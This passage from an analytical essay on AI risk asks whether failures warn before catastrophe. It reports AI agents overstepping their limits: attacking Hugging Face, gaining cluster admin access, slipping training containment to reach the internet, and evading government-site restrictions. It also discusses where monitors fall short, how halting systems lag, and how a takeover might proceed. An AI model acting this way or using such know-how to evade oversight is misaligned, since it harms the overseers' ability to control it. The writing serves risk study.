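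Suppose a monitor catches one failed attempt in five. It has an 87 per cent chance of catching at least one of nine failures, but only a 20 per cent chance of catching a single failure. The monitor therefore looks better when the attacker fails more often. A company that tests its monitoring on clumsy models could become more confident just before a more skilful model produces far fewer failures to detect.

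Detection can still help, since monitors can also improve and may catch an agent during a successful step rather than a failed one. But a company can't assume that a more dangerous agent will produce more warnings.

### Cotra's reading of the July attack

Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, was more worried afterward than METR's May report would suggest. In *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview about the investigation, the podcaster Dwarkesh quotes her as saying that "this might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". In later posts, she seems to have meant that agents would probably be able to establish a rogue deployment within about six months, or by around the end of February 2027.

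One reason for her view is that the agents had already organised themselves and kept going for days without OpenAI understanding what was happening. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, such a group could then gain access to more capable models inside the company, which could protect and expand the operation and take over more of the company's systems.

Platformer adds that agents had already taken a step in this direction. OpenAI reported that agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between 13 and 19 July, after the period that the outside investigators examined. Little is publicly known about what the agents did with that access.

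There are good reasons to doubt that this came close to a loss of control. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody has shown that they were trying to stay running after it. The deployment was not robust, in METR's terms, because when many runs ended at once, the remaining agents had no apparent plan for restoring the others, and OpenAI was later able to stop using the model altogether.

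After establishing a rogue deployment, a group of agents hidden in a company's computers would still need a means of harming millions of people, such as a weapon, control of physical systems, or people willing to act for it. Sceptics who replied to Cotra argued that most of the routes one could name would not be available within six months. Developers can use that time to make the next attempt harder, and they are more likely to try after such a conspicuous attack.

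The disagreement is therefore largely over what happens after a rogue deployment starts. If the company would soon find it and shut it down, the sceptics are right to regard it as a serious security incident. If it could hide, copy itself elsewhere and use better models as they appeared, it would have time for trial and error, and nobody could end the campaign. The July attack is evidence that agents can start a rogue deployment, but it shows much less about whether they could survive a determined effort to remove them, because these agents hardly tried to avoid removal.

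### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI wrote on 20 July that the persistence of long-running models gives them more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that its tests had missed but that appeared during limited internal use of one such model. The company paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests. Warnings should lead to this kind of response, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were already running by then.

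In August, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It also changed its rules so that a training run stops if staff cannot clear a monitor's alarm in time, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports. In June and July, the agents had continued when staff did nothing. Anthropic, by contrast, argued in August that its safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down.

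The new system was soon tested in a real incident. On 20 September, a research model in training was supposed to be using a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and contacted a public chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown then failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

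OpenAI noticed and understood what was happening far faster than it had in July, but it failed at the last step. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. No serious harm seems to have followed, but a model with a more harmful aim than answering a research question would also have had two and a half hours to act.

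OpenAI stopped that run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

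During the pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases, like those for aircraft and nuclear power, as a goal the company cannot yet meet.

By November, OpenAI had a central system that could halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Training now has no internet connection, and a run stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* adds that the company's strongest models continually look for weaknesses in the containment.

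Thirty-five seconds is much faster than two and a half hours, but it is counted from when somebody gives the order. In September, 18 minutes passed before a person acknowledged the alert. If that person had ordered a halt immediately and the new system had worked, the model would still have been on the internet for nearly 19 minutes. The system also works only on jobs that OpenAI controls, so it would not stop a copy of a model running on somebody else's computers, or malicious software that an agent had already released.

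Outsiders may notice problems that the company misses. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, including METR, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Assessors who can look only where the company agrees may miss problems it hasn't thought of.

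Notification was also slow. TechSpot reports that in June an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics, and that the authorities did not hear about it until September. During those three months, other defenders could not use a warning that might have helped them.

### Comparing types of catastrophe

How much warning a failure gives depends on the kind of harm. In the table, E marks entries based on recorded cases and J marks entries based on judgement. The costs listed are the attacker's.

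| Type of harm | Speed of feedback | Cost of a failed attempt | Chance that people notice | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Seconds to hours (E) | Low if any victim will do, higher for a chosen one (E) | Uneven, from minutes to months (E) | Systems recover, but stolen data stays stolen (E) |
| Infrastructure failure | Seconds, once service stops (E) | Probable loss of access (J) | Low during preparation, near certain once service stops (E) | Service can return within hours, but deaths are permanent (E) |
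| Biological attack | Days or longer, often unclear (E) | Low for Aum (E), probably higher today (J) | People noticed Aum's attempts without understanding them (E) | An outbreak may be hard to contain (J) |
| Military escalation | Minutes to days (E) | Possible retaliation (J) | Very high for an open attack (J) | Possible until leaders use their worst weapons (J) |
| Seizure of control | None on the whole plan in advance (J) | Probably final (J) | Lower for early steps than for open ones (J) | Possibly none (J) |

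The best evidence on this question comes from cyberattacks, where persistence also works best. AI agents have failed many times on real networks without anybody noticing for weeks or months. But chance and vigilance can protect people, as when a maintainer refused the malicious code that an agent was pressing him to accept.

Attacks on infrastructure have a quiet stage followed by a very visible one. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had been inside the power companies' networks for months, so they had plenty of time to learn how the systems worked. The blackout revealed the intrusion immediately, and staff restored power within hours, mostly by operating equipment by hand. An attacker may therefore be able to learn by trial and error before the attack but get only one chance at the attack itself. To cause a longer blackout, the attacker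 would also have to prevent repairs, which is harder to practise.

The biological entries depend heavily on Aum, and one group from the 1990s is a poor guide to what would happen now. Police forces and health agencies know about the subway attack, so they may well take strange smells and suspicious purchases more seriously. But feedback is still slow, and a failed attack that makes nobody ill may leave nothing to investigate. Aum's experience suggests that accuracy matters a great deal for biological attacks, since the group repeated them for years without success.

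The detection argument fits military escalation poorly, because detection is part of how the harm happens. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket and could not rule out an American missile. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin and his nuclear command case before officers decided that the rocket was no threat. Nobody was attacking, so the danger came from the warning system itself. If an AI system produced a false warning or an unauthorised military move, the other side's vigilance could make matters worse. Safety in such a crisis depends on having time to check and leaders who are willing to wait.

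No AI system has tried to seize control of a country or the world, so every entry in the last row is a judgement. Human coups offer a limited comparison, because plotters usually get one open attempt and face prison or death if it fails. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which about half (227) succeeded. Their count leaves out plots discovered before any open action, so the success rate for all plots was presumably lower.

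People can therefore succeed at a dangerous task that they can't rehearse in full. But most coup leaders already command soldiers and are familiar with the officers they need to win over. An AI agent that had to break into a government's systems from outside would have neither advantage. An agent that the government had already put in charge of military communications or personnel decisions would need far fewer steps, and its early steps might look like ordinary work.
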